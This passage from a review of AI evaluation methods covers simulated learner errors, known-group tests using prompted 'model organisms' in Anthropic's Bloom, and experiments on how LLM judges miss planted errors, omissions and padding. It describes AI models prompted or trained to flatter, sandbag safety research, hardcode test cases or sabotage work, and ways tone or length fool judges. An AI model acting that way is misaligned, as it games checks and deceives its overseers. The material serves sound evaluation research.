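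High plausibility ratings are therefore weak evidence that a manufactured set is realistic. Raters judge one example at a time, so they cannot tell whether the set contains each type of error in realistic proportions, and they may favour errors they easily recognise as a known type.

### Training on real mistakes

Researchers can also train the simulator on real learners' records. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on records from many learners, then specialised a copy for each of 60 individuals. They compared these copies with GPT-5.4, a much larger model that received each learner's profile in its prompt. In chess, the copies predicted a player's move 51.5% of the time, against 23.2% for GPT-5.4. The gains were much smaller in mathematics and English writing. In mathematics, the copies matched a student's choice among four answers 63.8%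 of the time, against 61.2% for GPT-5.4. In writing, they matched a learner's profile of errors with a score of 0.56, against 0.51.

These scores count good moves and correct answers as well as mistakes, so they do not show how well the copies reproduce errors. Yang and colleagues also measured whether a copy moves to the correct answer after a tutor's guidance, and in mathematics their copies did so 91.8% of the time. This is useful for training a tutor, but a model that ignored the guidance and solved the problem again would also score well. The measure can't distinguish this from learning without a comparison in which the feedback is irrelevant.

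Do and colleagues trained models to make that distinction, using the scripted responses from GPT-4o-mini. On arithmetic, this raised the selective flip score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 0.555, from near zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the second set of problems, the gain was only 0.09. Training can make a model hold on to a misconception, but the benefit varies, and few evaluators will want to train a model for each flaw they test.

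### Novices and failing models

Most evaluation sets are meant to represent the failures of language models, which are not necessarily like those of students, though the two overlap. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, without any persona. When a model chose a wrong letter, it was the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. Scoring the text of each option separately instead lowered the figure to between 39% and 44%.

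This is evidence that models can make student-like mistakes while trying to answer correctly. The overlap is partial, though, and the multiple-choice format makes overlap more likely, because teachers write the wrong options to tempt people and a model that errs has only three to choose from. In open-ended work, models also fail in ways that classroom research doesn't cover, such as adding an unsupported detail to an otherwise accurate summary of a long document.

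Realistic errors therefore have to resemble the failure under study. Raphael should get every subtraction with borrowing wrong in the same way, because pupils with his misconception do. A chatbot that invents a date may give a different one when asked again, and may correct itself as soon as a user objects. For a set of chatbot errors, a persona that abandons its mistake when challenged could be more realistic than one that defends it. Such a persona would count as a failure under the selective flip score, but that score measures how well a model imitates a pupil.

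The same applies to error frequencies. A list of students' common programming mistakes would be a poor guide for testing a checker of a frontier model's code, because such a model rarely makes basic errors like unmatched parentheses. The evaluator needs frequencies from that model's own faulty code, so they have to collect and classify some natural failures before generating more. Even a small sample could reveal types of error that the prompt had left out, though it would give only rough frequencies for the rare ones.

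## Known-group experiments: testing an evaluation on models prompted to misbehave

A manufactured failure can test whether a judge notices a flaw in one text. Many evaluations instead estimate how often a model shows some behaviour, such as flattery, over many conversations, and nobody knows the true rate for a real model. Evaluators can still test such an evaluation by giving a model a hidden system prompt that tells it to misbehave. The model should then score higher for the behaviour than it does without the prompt. Researchers call the prompted version a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

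### A method from psychology and medicine

The logic comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, where researchers call it known-groups validity. A researcher finds groups that almost certainly differ on a trait and checks whether a new test separates them. For a Swedish scale of how much nursing care patients need, *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement* predicted that patients in a combined medicine and stroke unit would need more basic care than those in a cardiac ward, who tend to be younger and more mobile. It also predicted no difference between two stroke units with similar patients. Testing the second prediction helps rule out the possibility that the scale is responding to other differences between the wards, such as how each hospital keeps its records.

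A known-group test is more demanding when the groups are more alike. *Psychometric evaluation of the Korean version of the Diabetes Symptom Checklist-Revised* divided 429 patients into four groups by severity of depression. Average checklist scores were 1.50 for patients without depression, 2.29 for mild, 4.00 for moderate and 8.31 for severe depression. The checklist separated the moderate and severe groups from each other and from the rest, but it did not reliably separate mild depression from none. Comparing only patients with no depression and patients with severe depression would have shown a very large difference without revealing this weakness.

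### Ten quirks in Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that turns a written description of a behaviour into an evaluation. A language model analyses the description and writes scenarios likely to elicit the behaviour. A model then simulates the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test. A judge scores the behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour, and the elicitation rate is the share of conversations that reach it.

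To check the tool, Gupta and colleagues used ten "quirks" from earlier Anthropic work, including flattery, excessive deference to users, defending the moral worth of inanimate objects, and becoming more and more energetic during a conversation. For each quirk, they tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without a system prompt describing the behaviour. Where they knew Sonnet 4 already had the quirk, they used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for both conditions. They hid the prompt from the judge and from the model running the conversation. They ran 50 conversations per condition and repeated this three times. They did all of this both with and without example transcripts of the quirk, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

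The evaluation distinguished prompted models from unprompted ones for nine of the ten quirks, and the examples made no noticeable difference. In Anthropic's published chart, the elicitation rate for defending objects was near 0% without the prompt and about 70% with it. For deference to users, it rose from about 0% to about 44%.

The exception was self-promotion. With example transcripts, the unprompted model's rate was about 65% and the organism's was about 57%. When the team read the transcripts, they found that the unprompted model did promote itself about as often as the organism. The organism's lower rate probably means little. If the 150 conversations in each condition were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from the organism scoring 19 points lower to 3 points higher.

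A model prompted to misbehave may not do so in most of its conversations. According to a second model's summary of the results, the model prompted to show "contextual optimism" scored 7 to 9 in only 24% of conversations and 1 to 3 in 60%. Either the scenarios seldom gave it an opportunity to show the behaviour, it often failed to follow its prompt, or the judge missed the behaviour. Labelling all these conversations as flawed would repeat the mistake of assuming, without checking, that the model behaved as prompted.

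### The judge and the model running the conversation

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1, the judge in the quirk experiment, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. According to Anthropic, GPT-5 reached 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.23. The ranking may be somewhat unfair because the team refined the judging prompts by studying the mistakes of the two leading Claude models.

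With 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts for each are too few to show whether the judge is reliable on any particular behaviour. The team also chose transcripts from across the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among similar transcripts. A judge that added two points to every score would keep the same rank correlation but put many more conversations over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this last concern by sorting the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most at the two ends.

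The model running the conversations also affected the results. For three of the quirks, the team gave the same scenarios to four different models and kept Opus 4.1 as the judge. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the organism for increasing energy scored only about 1 point higher than the unprompted model, compared with about 6 points when any of the other three did. The organism and the judge stayed the same, so the drop must have come from how GPT-5 handled the conversation. The nine successes therefore apply only to the combination of models used, and a team that changes any of them should rerun the test.

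### How much a separation proves

The equation for an imperfect judge shows why separating two extreme groups is a fairly easy test. Let q₁ be the true rate of the behaviour in the organism and q₀ the true rate in the unprompted model. If the judge has the same sensitivity s and false-alarm rate a for both, then

difference in elicitation rates = (q₁ − q₀)(s − a).

If a model prompted to misbehave does so in 90% of conversations and an unprompted model does so in 10%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate will flag 82% of the prompted model's conversations and 18% of the unprompted model's. A judge with the same false-alarm rate that misses half of all misbehaviour will flag 46% and 14%. With 150 conversations in each condition, chance is very unlikely to explain either gap, so both judges pass the known-group test.

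Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on three models trained to sabotage work and two benign ones. The sabotaging models did not try to hide, and Anthropic described the exercise only as a test of whether the audit "succeeds in basic cases".

A separation between the groups also does not show what the judge responded to. A model told to flatter will probably do so in the most recognisable way, with lavish praise and exclamation marks. A model that learned flattery in training might instead leave out a criticism, and a judge that reacts to exclamation marks would miss it. Bloom's design makes this problem worse because the organism's system prompt reused the exact description from which the tool built its scenarios. The experiment shows that Bloom can find a behaviour that matches its own description. If that description covers only part of what people mean by flattery, the organism and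 the evaluation will share the same gap, and the test cannot reveal it.

It would help to check whether the prompt changed anything besides the target behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which covers organisms made by training, requires an organism to show the target behaviour reliably and to stay about as capable as the original model. Most of the earlier studies it lists reported little beyond the rate of the target behaviour. Gupta and colleagues do not report checking for other changes in Bloom's prompted organisms either, so the judge could have distinguished them from the normal model by output length or lower competence.

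Evaluators could test a prediction of no difference, as the nursing study did, by adding a decoy organism that has the style of the behaviour but not the behaviour itself. For flattery, the decoy could be effusive but tell users plainly when their work is bad. The evaluation should score it about the same as the unprompted model. If the decoy scores nearly as high as the flattering organism, the judge is measuring tone.

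### When the groups do not separate

By the same equation, the difference is zero if the two models misbehave equally often (q₁ = q₀) or if the judge does not distinguish misbehaviour from good behaviour (s = a). The elicitation rates alone cannot show which case applies, but reading the transcripts can, as it did for self-promotion in Bloom. The reader has to label both groups without knowing which group each transcript came from.

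A team could easily misread such a failure, as a forerunner of Bloom shows. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, introduced an agent that designs and runs its own evaluations. It distinguished between models with and without the ten quirks in 88% of runs. Anthropic found that the failures clustered in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* listed as self-promotion, research sandbagging (deliberately poor work on safety research) and hardcoding test cases (writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem).

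Bloom later distinguished the sandbagging and hardcoding organisms from the unprompted model, which suggests that these behaviours were detectable and the earlier agent was too weak to find them reliably. Neither tool distinguished the self-promotion organism. The unprompted model in Bloom's test also promoted itself, so the earlier agent may have failed on that quirk because there was little difference to find. The earlier agent's failures therefore probably had two causes, its own weakness and a poor comparison group.

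Replacing the comparison model is reasonable if someone has confirmed that the new one lacks the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues replaced theirs with Sonnet 3.7 for some quirks. But choosing comparison models for their contrast also makes the test easier. The success rate of nine out of ten therefore applies to groups picked to be far apart, and Bloom might separate fewer pairs of ordinary models.

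### Five personas for emotional support

An evaluation with several scales can be tested more strictly, because each persona should score high on some scales and low on others. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an instrument this way. It rates emotional support on seven scales, each from 1 to 10. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five different system prompts and ran each version through ten scenarios, including grief, burnout and suicidal thoughts. For three turns, GPT-5.5 played the person seeking support. The table lists the personas with their average scores for accurately reflecting the user's feelings.

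| Persona | What the system prompt asks for | Emotional reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard | Listen first, hold back advice, mention crisis services warmly, remember details | 9.4 |
| Sycophantic | Agree effusively and give advice on every turn | 8.5 |
| Advice-pusher | Always list at least three steps, even if the user only wants to vent | 5.4 |
| Flat affect | Give encyclopaedic information in bullet points, without empathy | 2.4 |
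| Refusal-only | Decline every time with a fixed three-sentence referral to outside help | 1.2 |

The gold standard came first on all seven scales, but Huang and colleagues call this nearly tautological, since its prompt asked for everything the scales reward. They put more weight on 16 predictions about which of two personas would score higher on a particular scale, 13 of which were right. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 1% of the time if the predictions were independent, but they aren't, because the same few personas appear in many of them. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not register the predictions before collecting the data.

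All three misses involve the refusal-only persona. It never gives advice of its own, so it should have scored high on advice restraint, but it scored 2.0, below even the advice-pusher's 2.4. It also names crisis services on every turn, yet it scored 2.1 for handling safety, the lowest of the five personas. The flat-affect persona scored 8.5.

Huang and colleagues count these misses in the instrument's favour. The scoring guide assigns a 1 for safety if the model refers the user elsewhere so fast that it "reads as deflection", and they argue that the judge correctly distinguished warm restraint from a brush-off. This is convincing for the safety scale, because the guide already contained the rule. It is less convincing for advice restraint, where the guide assigns a 1 for offering solutions to someone who is clearly venting, because a fixed referral is at most a very thin solution. Counting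 both hits and misses as support also leaves almost no result that could have counted against the instrument.

A simpler explanation is that the judge's overall impression of each persona influenced its scores on every scale. The order in the table also fits the scores Huang and colleagues quote for the other scales. For remembering details, for instance, the gold standard scored 9.4, flat affect 5.0 and refusal-only 1.1. The predictions failed for the refusal-only persona, whose predicted scores departed most from its general quality. Across the 49 models in the main study, one common factor accounted for 87.4% of the variation in the seven scores.

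The sizes of the scores are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A judge with only an overall impression would be unlikely to give the flat-affect persona 8.5 for safety and 2.4 for emotional reflection. The instrument seems to register some differences between the scales, but the 13 correct predictions are weaker evidence of this than the scores, because they concern only the order of the personas.

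The sycophantic persona's score of 7.0 for advice restraint did not count as a miss, but it is just as puzzling, because the prompt told the persona to give advice on every turn. The model may have disobeyed and mostly sympathised, or the judge may have overlooked the advice because the replies were warm. Someone would have to count the pieces of advice in the conversations to find out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the persona and judged it, so a blind spot about its own way of giving advice could affect both the replies and the scores.

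### Grading the behaviour

To find the smallest difference an evaluation can detect, an evaluator needs personas of graded strength, like the four levels of depression in the Korean study. Several teams have tried versions of this, mostly with single answers or questionnaires.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", to people describing a conflict. About 1,000 participants rated the replies, and perceived sycophancy rose from level to level as intended. Four language models then rated each reply 100 times without knowing its level. The models reproduced the order, but their scores were calibrated differently from people's. Applying a cut-off such as 7 out of 10 to the models' scores may therefore label more or fewer replies as sycophantic than people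 would.

Participants trusted the replies most at intermediate levels of sycophancy, so an evaluation validated only on the most effusive persona has been shown to work only on sycophancy that users already tend to distrust. But the study cannot separate the effects of sycophancy and style, because its definitions of the levels paired stronger agreement with a warmer tone.

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) checked for style differences in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They had a model write a neutral answer, then rewrite it three times to be more and more sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction. Across the seven levels, politeness, hedging and similar features changed only modestly, and length did not rise steadily. The judge's sycophancy scores climbed steeply, with a rank correlation of 0.887 between level and score.

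That figure is weak evidence that the judge can distinguish neighbouring levels of sycophancy. A judge that could only sort answers into "below neutral", "neutral" and "above neutral" would reach about 0.93 on seven equally common levels, without telling any of the three sycophantic levels apart. The neutral answers also had a median score of 8.0, so the judge already rated the comparison group as sycophantic. An evaluator needs the results for each pair of neighbouring levels, especially neutral and the first level above it.

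*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to a standard personality questionnaire. It added opposite, weak or strong versions of 15 psychological traits to descriptions of 100 invented people, and language models then answered the questionnaire in those roles. For large models trained to follow instructions, strong descriptions moved the scores in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time, and opposite descriptions did so 95% to 97% of the time. This task is easier than judging a conversation, though, because the model has just read a description of the trait and only has to answer "true" or "false" to related statements.

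Words such as "slightly" or "strongly" in a prompt also do not correspond to fixed amounts of behaviour. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Persona Dosing* with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They measured how strongly a trait appeared at several settings and used the resulting curve to choose the setting for a requested score. With Qwen3-8B, requests for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on new questions. However, between 6 and 14 of the 28 combinations of trait and target could not be reached, depending on the model.

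Evaluators could calibrate persona prompts in the same way, by writing several versions and measuring what each one produces. Jin and colleagues measured the trait with a language model, which would be circular if the aim were to validate a language-model judge. In that case, people would have to rate the outputs first.

None of these studies runs a conversational evaluation such as Bloom on organisms of graded strength and reports the weakest one that the evaluation can distinguish from the unprompted model. Such a test would need many more conversations than Bloom's. An evaluator with a perfect judge would need nearly 600 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 2% to 5% of conversations, and one with an imperfect judge would need more.

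## Controlled experiments on judges: confident errors, omissions and padding

Testing a judge on single texts takes fewer resources than testing a whole conversational evaluation, because an evaluator can plant one flaw in a sound answer and see whether the verdict changes. Most of these experiments edit the flaw into finished text instead of using a persona prompt, so the two versions match closely. Judges catch some flaws far more often than others, and the evidence and instructions they receive can matter as much as the choice of model.

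### Confident errors in medical answers

Medical benchmarks often score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the results add up to a score. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores fall when an answer contains a clinically important mistake. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three benchmarks, and a second model edited each answer to add one error from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, wrong diagnoses and invented studies. The second model worked without the rubric, so it could not target or avoid the criteria. A program then checked the size of each edit, and a language model confirmed that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment.

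Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, read 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the flawed copy. Farrow and colleagues gave the rubric 1 point when the original scored higher, half a point for a tie and nothing when the flawed copy scored higher. A perfect rubric would average 1, and guessing would average 0.5. HealthBench had the highest average, 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the flawed copy (2 × 0.599 − 1). HealthBench Professional, which has about 2 criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11, averaged close to 0.5.

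The grading model may have read the answers correctly and still scored them as tied. If a criterion only requires the answer to recommend paracetamol, an answer with a hundredfold overdose meets it. Rubrics worked better when a criterion named the specific fact the error changed. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from the most detailed rubrics, and ties on the hardest cases rose from 3.6% to 39%. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed that these could affect care. It is hard to list in advance every number that an answer might get wrong.

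The team also tried a method that needs no such list. For 380 pairs with tied scores, a model split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubrics had missed. It also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may be right, because nobody had verified the originals, but reviewing flags on more than half of ordinary answers would take a lot of work.

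### False values from altered sources

Judges did much better when they were given the true value. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took questions with source passages and had a model change one fact consistently in all the passages. In one case, the model changed the rise in women's professional basketball attendance during Caitlin Clark's first season from 48% to 35%. Three models (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing about the changes.

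No prompt contained an instruction to make a mistake, so the answers carry no traces of one, and the false value fits the text around it. The answers are therefore closer to semi-natural failures than to persona-prompted ones. The method's weakness is low label fidelity. Only 49% of the answers gave the false value alone, and another 6% gave both values. In the rest, the models refused, pointed out a conflict in the evidence, gave the original value or failed to address the altered fact.

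The table shows how often the judges reported an error, calculated from the published counts for the 275 questions whose alterations passed every check.

| What the answer did | Verdicts | Share reporting an error |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the false value | 1,212 | 84.6% |
| Gave both values | 135 | 65.2% |
| Gave only the true value | 42 | 0% |
| Said that the evidence conflicted | 54 | 90.7% |
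| Refused or called the evidence insufficient | 400 | 38.3% |
| Was off-task or unusable | 606 | 4.1% |

The judges caught about 83% of the planted errors. They also flagged 19% of the answers labelled as free of the planted error, but not all of these flags were false alarms. The label recorded only whether an answer adopted the planted error, while the judges were looking for any error. When people reviewed 25 of these flags, they found no clear false alarms: each answer contained a different error, had adopted the planted one after all, or was too unclear to classify. The false-alarm rate is therefore below 19%, but the review can't show how far below, because the reviewers chose cases to explain the flags rather than to estimate a rate.

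The same problem affects any set whose labels record one planted flaw. Those labels are enough to measure how often a judge catches that flaw, but measuring how often the judge raises false alarms requires someone to check the rest of the text for other flaws.

Selvam and Ghosh also tested whether judges are more lenient toward their own model's answers. For each answer, they compared the judge that had written it with the other two. The difference in sensitivity was 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher. In RankJudge, by contrast, models ranked higher on conversations they had written. This may be because RankJudge's generator planned the flaws, whereas the false answers in Selvam and Ghosh's study were unplanned mistakes, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

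### Omissions in explanations

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared omissions with two other flaws in explanations of moral judgements. Each explanation described an image and a short scenario, reasoned step by step, and concluded that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The team took explanations that two annotators had judged sound, then deleted a step the conclusion depended on, made one step contradict another, or added an invented detail. In a sample of 120 edited explanations, annotators found the intended flaw in 95.8% and an unintended one in 3.3%.

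Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. A judge model answered the same question, and the team also tried two more specific prompts.

| Who looked for errors | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Judge with the same general question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
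| Judge given definitions of the three flaws | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Judge also told to look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When asked the general question, the judge flagged 31% of explanations with an omission and 20% of sound ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The six models in the main comparison caught 30% to 68% of omissions, which were also the hardest flaw for each model.

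Taking a majority vote over several runs would make a judge's verdicts more consistent, but it wouldn't recover most of the omissions the judge misses. Park and colleagues ran a judge five times on each of 50 explanations with omissions, and it caught the omission in 28.4% of the runs. If every omission had that chance of being caught in each run, about 81% of them would have been caught at least once. Only 42% were, so the judge was missing the same omissions repeatedly.

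People also flagged more explanations when the conclusion differed from the benchmark's. They flagged 4% of the sound explanations and 31% of those with an omission when the conclusion matched, compared with 27% and 48% when it didn't. The two rates rose by similar amounts, which suggests that an unwelcome conclusion made people more suspicious without making them better at finding missing steps. In an evaluation set where every flawed answer also reaches a wrong conclusion, readers could appear to find flaws when they are only disagreeing with the conclusion.

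Judges spot omissions much more easily when they can see the complete version. *Judging the Judges* includes 25 pairs in which one answer is complete and the other stops early. All five judges in the study preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. These omissions were easier to spot partly because a text that breaks off is more noticeable than one with a step missing from the middle, and partly because the judge could read the missing content in the other answer. A high score on pairs like these is therefore weak evidence that a judge will catch omissions when it sees one answer at a time.

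### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also changed how certain the explanations sounded. They replaced individual words to make a hedged version ("might", "perhaps") and a confident one ("definitely", "clear"), and checked that the versions were about the same length. People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the conclusion and stated trust hardly changed.

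These averages are so low that they evidently include sound explanations as well as flawed ones. Part of the ten-point drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording hides at least some real flaws.

The experiment tested the effect of tone only on people. Automatic judges can react strongly to other changes of tone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight models that return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. An emotional tone is different from a confident one, and ordinary language-model judges from 2026 were less biased overall, but the result is a reason to keep tone the same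 across the deficient and competent personas. If only the competent persona ever hedges, a difference in scores could come from the error or from the wording.

### Telling the judge what to look for

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the largest improvement came from defining the three flaws in the judge's prompt. With the definitions, the judge caught 79% of omissions instead of 31%, with no more false alarms on sound explanations. This is useful advice for someone who knows that omissions are the main risk in a product, and 79% is a fair measure of how the improved judge handles that type of planted omission.

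The judge's performance with the definitions in its prompt is a poor measure of how it would handle flaws that nobody expected. The definitions came from the same list the researchers had used to plant the flaws. Every flawed explanation contained something on the list, and very few contained anything else, so the prompt narrowed the judge's search to the flaws that were present. In ordinary use, the judge will also meet flaws that its prompt doesn't mention. Park and colleagues call this a circularity, because the flaws that most need detection are the ones an operator hasn't anticipated.

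Focusing on one flaw can also make a judge worse at finding others. A judge prompted to look for missing premises caught 90% of omissions but flagged half of the sound explanations. It also caught fewer contradictions (82% instead of 98%) and fewer invented details (80% instead of 99%).

Farrow and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added the types on their list to a medical rubric. The new criteria caught 90.6% of invented studies and 86.4% of unnecessary referrals to urgent care. But the criteria also led the grader to reject real studies as invented, especially studies published after its training data ended.

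Evaluators who write both the flaws and the judge's prompt can easily create this advantage without noticing. One remedy is to have different people write the two. Another is to leave one flaw out of the prompt and measure how often the judge catches it. Comparing that rate with the rate when the prompt names the flaw would show how much the judge depends on being told what to look for.

### Padding and the preference for length

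Early judges often preferred padded answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new version before the original, so that a list of five points became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers. GPT-4 failed on 8.7%, or 2 out of 23, but with so few answers its true failure rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 27%. All three judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

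A year later, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much answer length could affect a leaderboard. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates how often the tested model wins. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own standard answers, telling it either to be "as concise as possible" while keeping all necessary information or to answer "with as much detail as possible". Its win rate was 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one.

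To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

P(the tested model wins) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(ΔL / σ) + D).

M is the difference in quality between the models, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of those length differences, and D allows for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large length differences. Setting ΔL to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

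| Win rate (%), raw → corrected | Told to be concise | No added instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The correction made the leaderboard harder to manipulate and raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Mixtral's results became almost identical under the three instructions, but the range for Claude 2.1 shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 percentage points.

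The experiment can't explain the remaining difference, because the instruction was to give detail, not padding. Claude's longer answers may have been more informative, in which case the judge was right to prefer them. The correction may also have been incomplete. Finding out would require reading the answers and separating new information from filler.

### When extra length is a flaw

A judge's preference for longer answers can be right or wrong, depending on what the extra text contains. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis which argued that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. Its remedy was AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares answers of matched length. This removes the advantage of length but doesn't show whether a judge recognises padding.

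The expansion pairs in *Judging the Judges* come closer to testing that. They were meant to lengthen an answer without adding facts. The longer answer is about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one, and the study treats a tie as the correct verdict. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12 and GPT-4o −0.04, although with 50 pairs neither score is clearly different from zero. The other three judges picked the longer answer more often, with scores of +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.44 for Llama 3.3.

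The study counts any preference as bias, including Claude's slight preference for the shorter answer. But if padding is a flaw, a judge should prefer the shorter answer, and even GPT-4o's near-zero score would then show a failure to penalise padding. The test by Zheng and colleagues has a similar ambiguity, since a judge passed if it called the padded and unpadded answers equally good. An evaluator therefore has to decide before the test whether padding should lower the score or leave it unchanged.

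The choice of which answer to pad also matters. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of correct answers in which one was less clear. A model lengthened the less clear answer, and the six judges kept their original verdict in 88% to 98% of cases. Padding changed an extra 2% to 11% of verdicts compared with asking the same question twice. But Lukassen and colleagues point out that padding the worse answer can only expose judges that reward length. A judge that penalises long answers would keep choosing the better one and appear unbiased. In a further experiment by Ye and colleagues, some of the same judges did penalise very long answers.

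*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large study, suggests that length matters much less to recent judges. It reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges tested on MT-Bench questions, and below 0.005 for 17 of them, but warns against generalising from one set of instructions and one measure of length. The figures can't be compared directly with the +0.44 for Llama, because the two studies define bias differently. Judges may also be largely unaffected by ordinary differences in length and still fail to detect deliberate padding.

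Formatting can interfere with a padding test too. A model told to fill space may add headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Padded and unpadded answers should therefore use the same layout.

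### How serious the judge thinks an error is

A judge can notice an error and still give it too little weight. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how 25 students and several language models rated Chinese image descriptions with four kinds of small error. Each flawed description differed from a correct one by a single character, which changed the person's age or gender, or the colour or type of a piece of clothing. Ratings ran from 0 to 100, with lower ratings for more serious errors. The table gives average ratings for descriptions shown with the image, calculated from the published statistical estimates.

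| Error | People | GPT-4o | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 37 | 25 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 48 | 29 |
| Age | 53 | 46 | 39 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 | 35 |

People rated a wrong colour much worse than a wrong age, while GPT-4o rated the two about the same. With a pass mark of 40, descriptions with colour errors would on average fail on the human scores and pass on GPT-4o's. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, ranked the errors in an order closer to the human one, but with smaller differences between their scores.

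Sun and colleagues suggest that the models lack the human brain's specialised colour processing. The experiment didn't test this, and because it used only eight test images and one practice image, the result may partly reflect the particular pictures. Human ratings also vary between studies. In the 2020 experiment by Van Miltenburg and colleagues, which this one adapts, people rated colour errors as worse than gender errors. Severity ratings therefore need to come from people who know what the text is for, since a wrong shirt colour is trivial in a holiday caption but serious in a description of a missing person.

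### Real damage and irrelevant changes

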